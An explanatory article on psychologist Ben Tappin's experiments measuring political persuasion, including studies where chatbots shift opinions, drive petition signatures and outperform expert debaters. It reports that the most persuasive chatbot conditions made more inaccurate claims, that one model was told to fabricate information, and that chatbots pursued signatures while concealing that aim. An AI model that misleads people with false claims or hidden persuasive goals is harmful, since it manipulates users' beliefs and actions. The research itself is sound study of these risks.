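# Ben Tappin on measuring the persuasive power of conversational AI

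## How Tappin measures persuasion, and what his experiments with fixed messages found

Ben M. Tappin is a psychologist and assistant professor at the London School of Economics (LSE). He runs large randomised experiments on political persuasion, at first with advertisements and short written arguments and more recently with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In an interview, LSE's *Dr Ben Tappin* (2025), he calls his field "persuasion" and says he studies when and why people change their minds, and when they do not. He began a PhD on religious belief in 2015. A year later, many observers were blaming propaganda and misinformation for the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's first election. Tappin thought the evidence for this was weak, and switched to politics. His staff page, LSE's *Dr Ben Tappin*, also lists a tie to the Human Cooperation Lab at the Massachusetts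 Institute of Technology (MIT) and a Leverhulme Trust fellowship to study microtargeting, which means using data about people to choose which message each of them gets. Nearly all of his research is joint work, and colleagues led several of the best-known studies.

### The logic of a persuasion experiment

A typical experiment begins with several thousand people recruited online. Each participant gives an opinion, for example on whether the United States should abolish the electoral college, and the researchers place the answer on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). A computer then randomly assigns each person to a treatment group, which is exposed to some form of persuasion, or a control group, which is not. Afterwards everyone answers the question again. The persuasive effect is the treatment group's average answer minus the control group's.

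Suppose both groups start at an average of 42, and at the end the treatment group averages 51 and the control group 43. The effect is 8 points rather than 9, because one point of the rise happened without any persuasion. Random assignment justifies the subtraction because it makes the two groups alike on average in age, party, stubbornness and everything else, including things nobody measured, so only the persuasion and chance can explain the gap. Asking for opinions at the start makes the estimate more precise, but the comparison is valid without it, and Tappin and his co-authors sometimes ask only at the end.

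A 10-point effect on this scale means that average agreement moved by 10 points, say from 40 to 50, not that one person in ten changed sides. Everyone might have shifted by 10 points, or a fifth of the participants by 50 points and the rest not at all. Someone who goes from 15 to 25 has moved by 10 points but still opposes the policy. Where researchers measure a vote or an action instead, one percentage point is one person in a hundred.

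The samples are large because the effects are usually small compared with the differences between people. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, comparing two groups of 500 people gives an estimate with a standard error of about 1.9 points, which is too imprecise to detect a true effect of 2 points reliably. With 5,000 people in each group, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points.

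The same logic can test explanations of why people resist persuasion. Political psychologists widely assume that party loyalty makes people unreceptive to arguments against the party line. In the interview with LSE, Tappin describes a 2023 experiment on this question as his favourite so far. Before asking participants for their views on an issue, he and his colleagues randomly assigned them to see the position of their favoured party's leader, an argument for the opposite position, both, or neither. If loyalty blocks arguments, the argument should persuade people less when they have just learned that their leader disagrees with it. Participants did move towards their leader's position when they saw it, but the argument remained about as persuasive, across a range of policies and demographic groups. Tappin had expected at least some loss of receptivity. The experiment could vary only whether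 participants saw a reminder of their leader's position, not their party loyalty itself, but within that limit it counts against the idea that committed partisans can't be persuaded.

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024), which Tappin co-authored, analysed a complete archive of 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning US campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020. The experiments tested 617 political advertisements on more than 500,000 respondents. Measured straight after viewing, the average advertisement shifted vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in lower-level races in 2018, 1.2 points in lower-level races in 2020 and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The team expected much smaller effects outside a survey. Advertisements 50% better or worse than average were common, but theories about tone, emotion or the choice of messenger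 hardly predicted which ones would do well.

### Does targeting make messages more persuasive?

If nobody can predict which advertisement will work, a campaign has to test them. It can also test which one works best for each kind of voter. Commercial firms sell this service, known as microtargeting, and it became notorious after the 2016 US election, when the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to aim messages at voters. It was much less clear whether microtargeting persuades anyone. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) set out to measure its advantage over cheaper ways of using the same advertisements.

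The main study had two phases, both run as survey experiments in 2022. More than 23,000 people took part in the first, according to MIT News' *Study*. The researchers tested messages supporting the US Citizenship Act of 2021, President Biden's immigration reform, and messages opposing a universal basic income. The control group received only basic information about the policy, while each of the other participants watched one video advertisement from a pool of 26, according to Druckman (2023) in *Persuasive Political Targeting*. The researchers also recorded characteristics such as age, gender, party and moral values. They then used a machine learning model to estimate from these data which message would most persuade each kind of person.

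In the second phase the team tried out the resulting rules on more than 5,000 new people. Fresh participants are essential here. With 26 messages and many kinds of person, some combinations will look excellent by luck, and a rule judged on the data that produced it would get credit for that luck. The researchers again used a control group and compared three strategies:

- a random message from the pool, as if the campaign had done no testing;
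- the single message that had performed best overall in the first phase;
- a targeted message, picked by the model from between one and four of the person's characteristics.

Targeting had a persuasive effect about 70% larger than that of the best single message and, Druckman reports, about 200% larger than that of a random one. These figures imply that the best single message was roughly three-quarters more persuasive than a random message. A campaign that tests its advertisements and shows everybody the winner therefore gets a good part of the benefit of targeting without needing personal data.

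A small invented example shows where the rest comes from. Imagine an electorate made of two equally large groups, and two messages.

| | Effect on group 1 | Effect on group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A for everyone | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Message B for everyone | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| A for group 1, B for group 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Picking a message at random yields 3.75 points on average, the best single message yields 4, and targeting yields 5. Targeting gains the extra point only because a different message works better on each group. If the effect of B on group 2 were 1 point instead of 4, A would be the best message for both groups, and targeting would send A to everyone and gain nothing over the best single message. Group 1 would still be three times as responsive to A as group 2, so it is not enough that some people are easier to persuade than others. The most persuasive message has to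 differ between groups, and the campaign needs data that identifies which message works best on whom.

The study's results are consistent with a gain that depends on circumstances, since targeting helped mainly on one of the two policies. On immigration, the targeted messages were more than twice as persuasive as the best single message, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, which implies a much smaller advantage for the messages against a basic income. Choosing messages by one characteristic, such as party, worked as well as choosing by several. David Rand, a co-author at MIT, told MIT News that the team therefore "didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works", in the sense that using more characteristics added nothing.

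That last result has two plausible explanations. People's rankings of political messages may really divide along a single attribute, which would make further attributes redundant. Or there may have been too few participants to detect the benefit of using more attributes. Spread over 26 messages, 23,000 participants come to at most about 900 per message, and four yes-or-no attributes would split those into 16 profiles of about 55 people each, far too few to measure a difference of a couple of points directly. If that is the reason, finer targeting might help someone with vastly more data. Rand doubts that campaigns can get that much data, because they rarely find out whose attitude or vote they changed, whereas a company selling goods on Facebook quickly learns who bought them and can keep improving its targeting.

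A second study in the same paper tested targeting across issues. The messages in the first study addressed one policy at a time, but here the team used professionally made videos on several issues, all pushing opinion to the left, and the model chose which issue to raise with each person. Targeting did no better than showing everyone one well-tested video, although it still clearly beat sending out untested videos. One video may have been the best for nearly everyone. The researchers regard this kind of campaign as less common than the single-issue kind, but the contrast is a reason not to apply the 70% figure to politics in general. That figure is also relative, so if the best single message moves opinion by 2 points, a 70% advantage adds 1.4 points.

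A language model can write a new message for each reader instead of choosing from a fixed stock. Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford, who later led most of the AI studies Tappin co-authored, tested whether this makes messages more persuasive with Helen Margetts in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). Their system gave OpenAI's GPT-4 up to ten facts about a participant, seven demographic and three political, and GPT-4 wrote a tailored message. More than 8,000 people took part. The tailored messages were persuasive, but on average no more so than GPT-4's best untargeted message. A separate team reached the same conclusion in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), where generic and customised messages both had effects of 2.5 to 4 points. Personalization also made only a small difference in Tappin's later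 experiments with chatbots.

### Larger AI models and written messages

Tailoring added so little that the more pressing worry was that models would become more persuasive as developers made them larger. Leaders of AI companies had warned of this, and many other abilities of language models do improve with size. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested it directly in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*.

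The team used 24 models. Twenty-two were openly available and had from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training and the usual measure of its size. The other two, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were among the strongest commercial systems of early 2024. Companies adapt their models for users in different ways, which would have made it harder to isolate the effect of size. Hackenburg and his colleagues therefore started with versions of the open models that had not been adapted, and gave each the same brief training in following instructions, on 10,000 examples. None of this training aimed at persuasion. Each model then wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten US policy positions, for 720 messages in all. The positions included both left-leaning and right-leaning ones, such as voting rights for convicted felons and more border restrictions.

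In April and May 2024, 25,982 US adults each read one message by an AI, one by a human writer, or nothing, and then answered four questions about the policy. Their opinions weren't measured beforehand, so the estimates rest entirely on the comparison with the control group, who read nothing. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.07 to 7.48. Tappin had already found the human messages persuasive in earlier work. None of the models significantly beat them, but several matched them, including some with only 7 to 13 billion parameters. In a related paper in *AI & Society* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and two others found that GPT-4 also rivalled human experts at persuading people on polarised US issues.

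Larger models were more persuasive, but each additional parameter helped less. In the team's preregistered analysis, the effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or about 0.9 points for every doubling in size. By this estimate, going from 5 to 10 billion parameters brings the same gain as going from 50 to 100 billion.

The first version of the paper, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), took its title from this curve. The published version rightly drops the word "law". A logarithmic curve flattens but never stops rising. At 1.26 points per unit, a model ten times larger would still gain 2.9 points, which could matter a great deal in a close election. For the published version, the team compared five curves, and a log-logistic one, which levels off towards a ceiling, fitted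 best. It implies that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than one point more persuasive than a model with 300 billion. Had a power law fitted best, further growth could have added as much as 5 points. The log-logistic curve did fairly clearly better on one standard measure of fit, but when the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its result from the others, most of the curves did about equally well. The finding that returns diminish is well supported, but the estimate of how little is left to gain is an extrapolation, and the researchers label this part of the analysis exploratory.

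They had a further reason to expect a ceiling. To find out why larger models were more persuasive, they scored the messages for length, variety of vocabulary, readability, and moral and emotional language. None of these predicted which models persuaded. A simpler measure, which they called task completion, did predict this. It gave a message one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing the assigned side. Models averaging 2 points or less out of 3 did not persuade people at all, and nearly all the gains came between 2.5 and 3. After they adjusted for this score, the link between size and persuasiveness shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. It seems the small models were less persuasive largely because they rambled, lost the subject or argued for the wrong side. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect scores, so greater size could not improve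 them in this way.

The explanation is plausible but not proven. The researchers randomised which message people read, so they can be confident that the messages caused the effects they measured. They could not randomise how coherent a model is, and coherence may accompany some other quality of larger models that they did not score. Their sample also leaned liberal, Democratic and female, which could inflate all the effects together but would probably not change the shape of the curve.

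Effects varied less between models than between issues or individual messages. After accounting for model size, the standard deviation was about 1 point between models, 2.3 between issues and 3.4 between messages. In the 2024 version, Hackenburg and colleagues report that opinion on affirmative action barely moved and larger models gained little, while both the average effect and the gain from size were greater for the privatisation of veterans' healthcare. They leave open whether size really matters more on some issues. If doubling a model's size adds half a point where the average effect is small and a full point where it is large, the proportional gain may be the same.

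The team's estimated ceiling of about 12 points across the ten issues applies to a single short text from a model that had no special training in persuasion and no information about its reader. Hackenburg and colleagues expected that training a model to persuade might raise the ceiling, and they suspected that large models had abilities they could not use in a 200-word message. Unlike a fixed text, a chatbot can answer an objection or supply the particular fact that a doubtful reader asks for.

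## The conversation experiments: what makes a chatbot change political opinions

Tappin and Hackenburg jointly led three survey experiments with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They wanted to find out how much more persuasive a chatbot is when it can reply, and what else makes it persuasive. They and their colleagues published the results in *Science* in December 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. The project was about three times as large as the study of static messages. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 42,357 British adults took part a total of 76,977 times, many of them more than once.

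Participants first rated their agreement with a political position on the 0–100 scale and explained their view in writing. Most of them then chatted with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them of that position, and rated their agreement again. The 707 positions were balanced between left and right and covered subjects from housing to national security. A conversation could run from two to ten turns. Participants earned their fixed fee after two, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

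The team also chose at random which of eight strategies the chatbot would use, whether it received information about the person and, in the later experiments, whether it had extra training in persuasion. This allowed the team to estimate the effect of each factor separately.

Some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of talking to the model. These static messages moved opinion by 6.1 and 6.9 points, respectively. Conversations with the same models moved it by 2.94 and 3.60 points more. The team reports these advantages as 41% and 52%, although 2.94 is about 48% of 6.1.

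A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained, which the team takes as evidence of durable change. But conversation had lost almost all of its advantage over a static message. People who had talked to GPT-4o in the first round of conversations still differed from the control group by 3.2 points, and people who had read its static message differed by 3.0 points. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a lasting advantage of about a point.

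### Model scale, training and personalization

The team measured a model's scale by the amount of computation used in its initial training. Across 17 models, each tenfold increase in computation was associated with an additional 1.59 points of opinion change (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The increase was 1.83 points among the open models that the researchers trained identically for conversation, which give the cleanest comparison. The smallest of these, with half a billion parameters, moved opinion by 1.2 points, and the largest, with 405 billion, by 8.7. A flexible curve did not predict the results significantly better than a straight line, so the team found no firm sign of the ceiling it had estimated for static messages.

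Among models that companies had already adapted for their users, scale did little to predict how persuasive a model was. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), both of which the team believes to be much larger. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 moved it by 8.6. In a direct comparison across all conditions of the third experiment, the newer version led the older one by 3.50 points, more than the 3.19 points the team estimates a hundredfold increase in computation would add.

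Hackenburg and Tappin attribute the gap to post-training, the training after the initial stage that shapes how a model behaves. This is plausible, but they had to infer it because OpenAI does not disclose how large the two versions are or how it trained them.

The researchers could test post-training directly on open models, and they tried two methods. In the simpler one, imitation, they trained the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 points, which could easily be chance.

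The other method used a reward model, a second AI that scores possible replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how a person's opinion would change, based on the conversation so far. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. This method added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3.

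With this help, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama went from 5.9 points to 9.0, about level with the older GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with few resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. Their small model still relied on GPT-4o to choose its replies, though. The reward model helped commercial models much less, adding 0.63 points on average. The team suspects that these models' drafts are too similar for the choice between them to matter much.

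Personalization had an even smaller effect. In some versions, the chatbot received the person's initial rating and written explanation. In others, the researchers used these and nine further details, such as age and party, to train the chatbot or the reward model. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no version added more than one point. The result suggests that people differ little in which arguments persuade them best. This average may understate how much personal information helps, since even a chatbot without it could respond to what the person wrote.

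### Do facts do the persuading?

The chatbot's strategy came from its prompt, the instructions it received before the conversation. The basic prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, and its average effect was 8.34 points. A prompt to concentrate on facts and evidence had an average effect of 10.60 points, 27% higher. The table compares all eight prompts. Its last two columns cover only the third experiment, which used the most advanced models.

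| Strategy | Instruction to the chatbot | Effect relative to basic prompt, all experiments (points) | Effect relative to basic prompt, third experiment (points) | Factual claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and much evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Free choice | Use any or none of the other strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Use techniques from UK parliamentary debates | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
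| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell personal and compelling stories | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the person's own moral values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which come from research on how people persuade each other, both did worse than using no strategy. The team does not conclude that they are weak in general, since listening may matter less when a machine does it.

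Hackenburg and colleagues explain the pattern by information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the chatbot makes in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 such claims from more than 91,000 conversations. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in a sample of 198 messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim went with a gain of 0.30 points. The team estimates that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions in the experiments, and 75% among the commercial models.

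The experiments do not establish that the claims themselves persuaded people. They randomized which strategy a chatbot used, but not how many claims it made. An instruction to use facts may also make replies longer or more confident, and either could change minds. Across strategies, the correlation between claims and persuasion is 0.77, but with only eight strategies the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be anywhere from very weak to almost perfect.

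Some of the detailed results also fit the explanation poorly. In the third experiment, chatbots with the norms prompt made 7.6 more claims per conversation than those with the basic prompt. At 0.30 points per claim, they should have been about 2.3 points more persuasive, but they were 0.9 points less persuasive. On the open models, the reward model led to 1.15 extra claims, which should have added about 0.35 points, but it added 2.32. With the information prompt in the third experiment, Grok 3 made the most claims of any model, 35 per conversation, and moved opinion by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5 made 22 and moved opinion by 15.5 points.

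The team found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with participants' own ratings of how much they had learned, so errors in counting claims are unlikely to have produced it. But people may say they learned a lot because they changed their minds. Information density is probably part of the explanation, although the relevance or quality of the claims may matter as much as their number. A later experiment that slowed an AI to human speed tests the role of information density more directly.

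### The loss of accuracy

The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate every claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy, and counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. Its ratings correlated with the fact-checkers' ratings at 0.84. This comparison covered only messages from the older GPT-4o, so how well the method worked on the newer models is less certain.

Overall, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but the share was lower in many of the most persuasive conditions. With the information prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts. In the third experiment, GPT-4.5's accuracy was 72% with the information prompt and 82% with the others. The newer GPT-4o was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one, and the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

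Models could be more accurate without being less persuasive. Among the open models given the same conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Imitating successful conversations raised the models' accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without making them less persuasive. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from particular ways of making a model persuasive, above all from pushing it to produce many facts.

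Hackenburg and colleagues think a chatbot's false claims are more likely a by-product than a cause of its persuasiveness, although it could invent whatever evidence would be most convincing. In the second experiment, they told the largest Llama model to use made-up information. It made more inaccurate claims than with the ordinary information prompt but was no more persuasive. Its effect was 0.73 points smaller, a difference that could be due to chance. They also compared conditions across all the experiments and, after adjusting for the total number of claims, found no evidence that those with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive.

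The first test was weak because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it could reveal little about the effect of a large increase. Together, the two results make it unlikely that false claims drove the main findings, but they don't show whether a chatbot that lied skilfully would be more persuasive.

### All the factors together

The researchers also estimated how persuasive a chatbot could be if someone combined the best model, prompt, training and personalization. They used a machine learning model to predict how persuasive each conversation would be from its combination of conditions, then selected the 500 with the highest predictions. The model made each prediction without using that conversation's outcome, so a conversation couldn't be selected just because it happened to go well. The researchers did not build such a chatbot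 and test it on new people.

The average effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, it was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. The chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation, four times the usual number, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

### How well do the findings hold up?

The participants were paid volunteers from Prolific, a research recruitment website, and they did not represent the British population. When the team reweighted its key analyses to match the census on age, sex and education, the results barely changed. Earlier research has also found that experiments on such volunteers give results similar to those on nationally representative samples. Hackenburg and colleagues trust the comparisons between factors more than the exact size of the effects, which seems right. Reweighting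 cannot correct for these people having agreed to pay attention. Some may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and changed their answers to match, although the effects that remained after a month suggest that this does not fully explain the results.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) is a more direct challenge, because it found no clear advantage for either conversation or tailoring. In two experiments in May 2024, with about 1,800 Americans each, GPT-4 tried to change people's minds on immigration or on teachers' political views in the classroom. It used a generic message, a tailored message, a six-turn argument or a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it encouraged people to find their own reasons to change. The interview was often the least persuasive. This is consistent with the poor result for deep canvassing, where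 the chatbot also spent its time getting people to talk instead of giving them information.

The two projects' results on tailoring are compatible, because Argyle and her colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 to 2 points or more and would have missed a gain of 0.43. The results on conversation also conflict less than they appear to. Argyle's messages had such small effects that an improvement of 41% to 52% would be a gain of only 1 to 2 points, around the limit of what her team could detect. The team also deliberately kept conversations short, and warns that longer ones might give different results. The larger experiments are better evidence that conversation helps at first, but the size of the advantage probably depends on the model, the issue and the length of the exchange.

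Companies have also released newer models since the conversation study. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven of them on 19,145 Americans in August and November 2025. The chatbots argued about raising the federal minimum wage to $15 and letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state tuition at state colleges. Participants answered on a five-point scale, where one step equals 25 points on a 0–100 scale.

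Converted in this way, the average effect in the first experiment was 14.2 points on tuition fees and 13.0 on the minimum wage. A campaign video on tuition fees had an effect of 10.4 points. In the second experiment, the effects ranged from 10.3 points for Grok 4 to 14.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chen and colleagues conclude that progress in general ability has made models substantially more persuasive. They base this partly on their previous work, in which an older model did no better than campaign advertisements.

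The increase is less obvious when the results are compared with those of the conversation study. The chatbots in the second experiment always argued against the participant's initial view, so the relevant comparison is with people in the British experiments who initially disagreed, for whom the average effect was already 15.2 points. The comparison is rough because the countries, issues and questions differ, but it does not suggest a large jump between the two sets of models. Neither study covers models released in 2026.

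The benchmark casts doubt on whether telling a chatbot to use facts makes it more persuasive. Chen and colleagues compared the same information prompt that Hackenburg and Tappin used with a plain instruction to persuade. They found no overall gain in the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side. On the full answer scale, the information prompt did better on both issues in both experiments, but by no more than about 1.5 points. These averages hide large differences between models, as the second experiment shows.

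| Model | Plain prompt (points) | Information prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Grok 4 | 8.2 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5 | 17.0 | 11.0 |

The estimates for single models are imprecise because the effects varied a lot between issues and between the two sides of each issue. But GPT-4.1 had also become less persuasive with the information prompt in the first experiment, so GPT-5's result is unlikely to be due to chance. The instruction to use facts seems to help some models and hinder others, so it cannot be a general rule about how AI persuades.

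To look for the reason, Chen and colleagues had an AI model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Citing sources and numbers had no clear association with how much people changed their opinions. Urging people to take a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 did this more often with the plain prompt. With the information prompt, it also hedged more, and hedging was associated with smaller changes of opinion. However, the researchers did not control when the chatbot used each technique, and it may be more likely to suggest calling a representative once the person has begun to agree with it.

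## Experiments on real actions and against expert human persuaders

The chatbot experiments described so far recorded what people said they thought, not what they did. Campaigns usually also need people to vote, give money or sign something. Kobi Hackenburg, Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot can get people to do such things in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. Hackenburg and Hewitt led the work jointly. Tappin, the last author, helped design the experiments and write the paper, but did not run the experiments or analyse the data.

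### Petitions and donations

The team ran two survey experiments in the UK, with 8,000 participants in September 2025 and 9,950 in March 2026. Some people took part in both, so there were 14,779 individuals. A computer assigned each of them one of eight real petitions, from organisations such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, the Electoral Reform Society and Compassion in World Farming. About four in five then talked to an AI model instructed to get them to sign without revealing this aim. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling or fluoride. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average.

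Afterwards, everyone had the chance to sign. The researchers counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website, entered their full name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation and pressed the button to sign.

The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The effects on money were smaller. In the first experiment, participants could donate part of a bonus of between 50p and £4, and those who had talked to the persuasive AI gave 4.9 percentage points more of it, or about 8p each. They were also 11.3 points more likely to let the petition's sponsor keep other money they had raised instead of moving it to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. The effect on effort was weaker. Participants could click up to 100 times to earn the organisation 3p per click,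 and the persuasion group made only 2.3 more clicks on average. That difference was no longer significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

The team reviewed earlier experiments on petitions and judged its own effects comparable to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. This comparison is rough because those experiments varied a great deal. The control group had no conversation about the petition, so the 12.8 and 19.7 points include any effect that a leaflet or a volunteer would also have had.

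### Changing minds and prompting action

The researchers also asked participants how strongly they supported the petition, before and after the conversation. This let them check whether the kinds of conversation that changed the most opinions also produced the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 conditions, pairing each of five AI models with three types of prompt. For each condition, they calculated the effect on support and the effect on signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasive strategies, it was 0.18.

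These correlations are based on very few conditions. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.05 across 15 conditions is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.55, and a correlation of 0.18 across eight conditions is compatible with one from about −0.6 to 0.8. Random error in the individual effects also tends to make a correlation look closer to zero than it is. The team found no evidence of a relationship, but there could easily be a moderate one.

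The results for the information strategy are stronger evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things. This fact-heavy approach had worked best in the conversation study. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200. But it raised signatures by 12 points, about the same as the 13 points for the random prompts.

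In the second experiment, the information strategy was again among the best at changing opinions but was the worst of the eight at getting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points. The best was a combined strategy (23.7 points), which let the model use any of the others. The next most effective were helping people plan when and how they would act (21.2) and leading them through a series of increasingly firm commitments (20.6). The other four strategies were stirring up emotion, describing the participant as someone who acts on their values, having them imagine regretting inaction, and explaining what a single person's action achieves.

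With about 1,000 people per strategy, the difference between any two strategies has a standard error of roughly 2 points. The 7.5-point gap between the combined strategy and the information strategy is too large to attribute to chance, but the order of the strategies in between is uncertain. The information strategy still had a large effect of 16.2 points, so facts about the issue did get people to sign, though less often than other appeals did.

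A further analysis by Hackenburg and colleagues, which split participants by their initial views, suggests a possible explanation. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the effect on signing came mostly from people who did. A new fact may move a sceptic from 2 to 4 on a seven-point scale, a big change of opinion, without giving them a reason to sign. A supporter who starts at 6 can hardly move up the scale, but may sign as soon as someone asks. Supporters' lack of room to move could account for part of this pattern, although the pattern held up when the team checked for that. The team treats the analysis as exploratory.

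If the explanation is right, it limits what anyone can infer from Tappin's earlier experiments, because they ranked models, prompts and training methods by their power to change opinions. A campaign that wants its existing supporters to act may need a different chatbot, and the researchers warn that inferring behaviour from opinions alone may be misleading.

### AI against expert persuaders

None of this shows how AI compares with people who persuade for a living. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that made that comparison between October 2025 and May 2026. The team revised the paper in November 2026 and narrowed its title to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Hackenburg led the project, and Tappin advised on its design and statistical analysis.

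The four experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three measured participants' opinions on ten UK policy positions before and after a typed conversation with either an AI or a human persuader. These conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuading models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and all used the information strategy.

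The researchers recruited three groups of skilled human persuaders to compare with the AI. They held a four-round tournament for 1,154 ordinary people and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which policy positions they would find easiest to argue, and everyone else, including the AI, had to use the same ones. The third group were canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

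| Persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £8 extra per conversation | 4 days' notice; about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £8.50 extra per conversation | 3 weeks' notice; about 8 hours of paid research; 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
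| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000 | A week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The extra payments per conversation depended on how well the person did relative to the AI, but the AI still outperformed every group by a clear margin. No individual seems to have outperformed it either. In the first two experiments, the team estimated a separate effect for each human persuader, and none was higher than the AI's average.

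Hackenburg and colleagues then invited the debaters back and gave the 43 who returned a coaching tool for two four-hour sessions. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. In the second experiment, they argued the same issues again.

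Coaching helped little, if at all. The debaters wrote slightly longer messages and packed in more facts, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5. Comparing the two sides within each experiment, AI's lead went from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it. (The 4.6 in the table is lower than 6.0 because it uses AI's average over three experiments.)

### The test at human speed

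The debaters' replies in the first experiment averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. The second experiment tested how much these differences mattered by including an AI that had to match the debaters' average reply length and speed.

Matching message length was awkward because the models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers adjusted each model's target every day to correct for the length of its earlier messages. If a model had averaged 55 words halfway through and the goal was 51, they would ask it for 47 words from then on. The slowed-down AI averaged 55 words per message and waited 92 seconds between messages.

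Under these limits on words and time, the AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters. Its lead over them fell from 4.1 points to zero, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

This is better evidence for the role of information density than the comparison of strategies in the conversation study. The researchers randomly assigned the limit, so they know it caused the loss of persuasiveness. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings fit the same explanation. Their ratings of the strength of their partner's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and after adjusting for the number of claims,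 the team found no significant difference between AI and humans.

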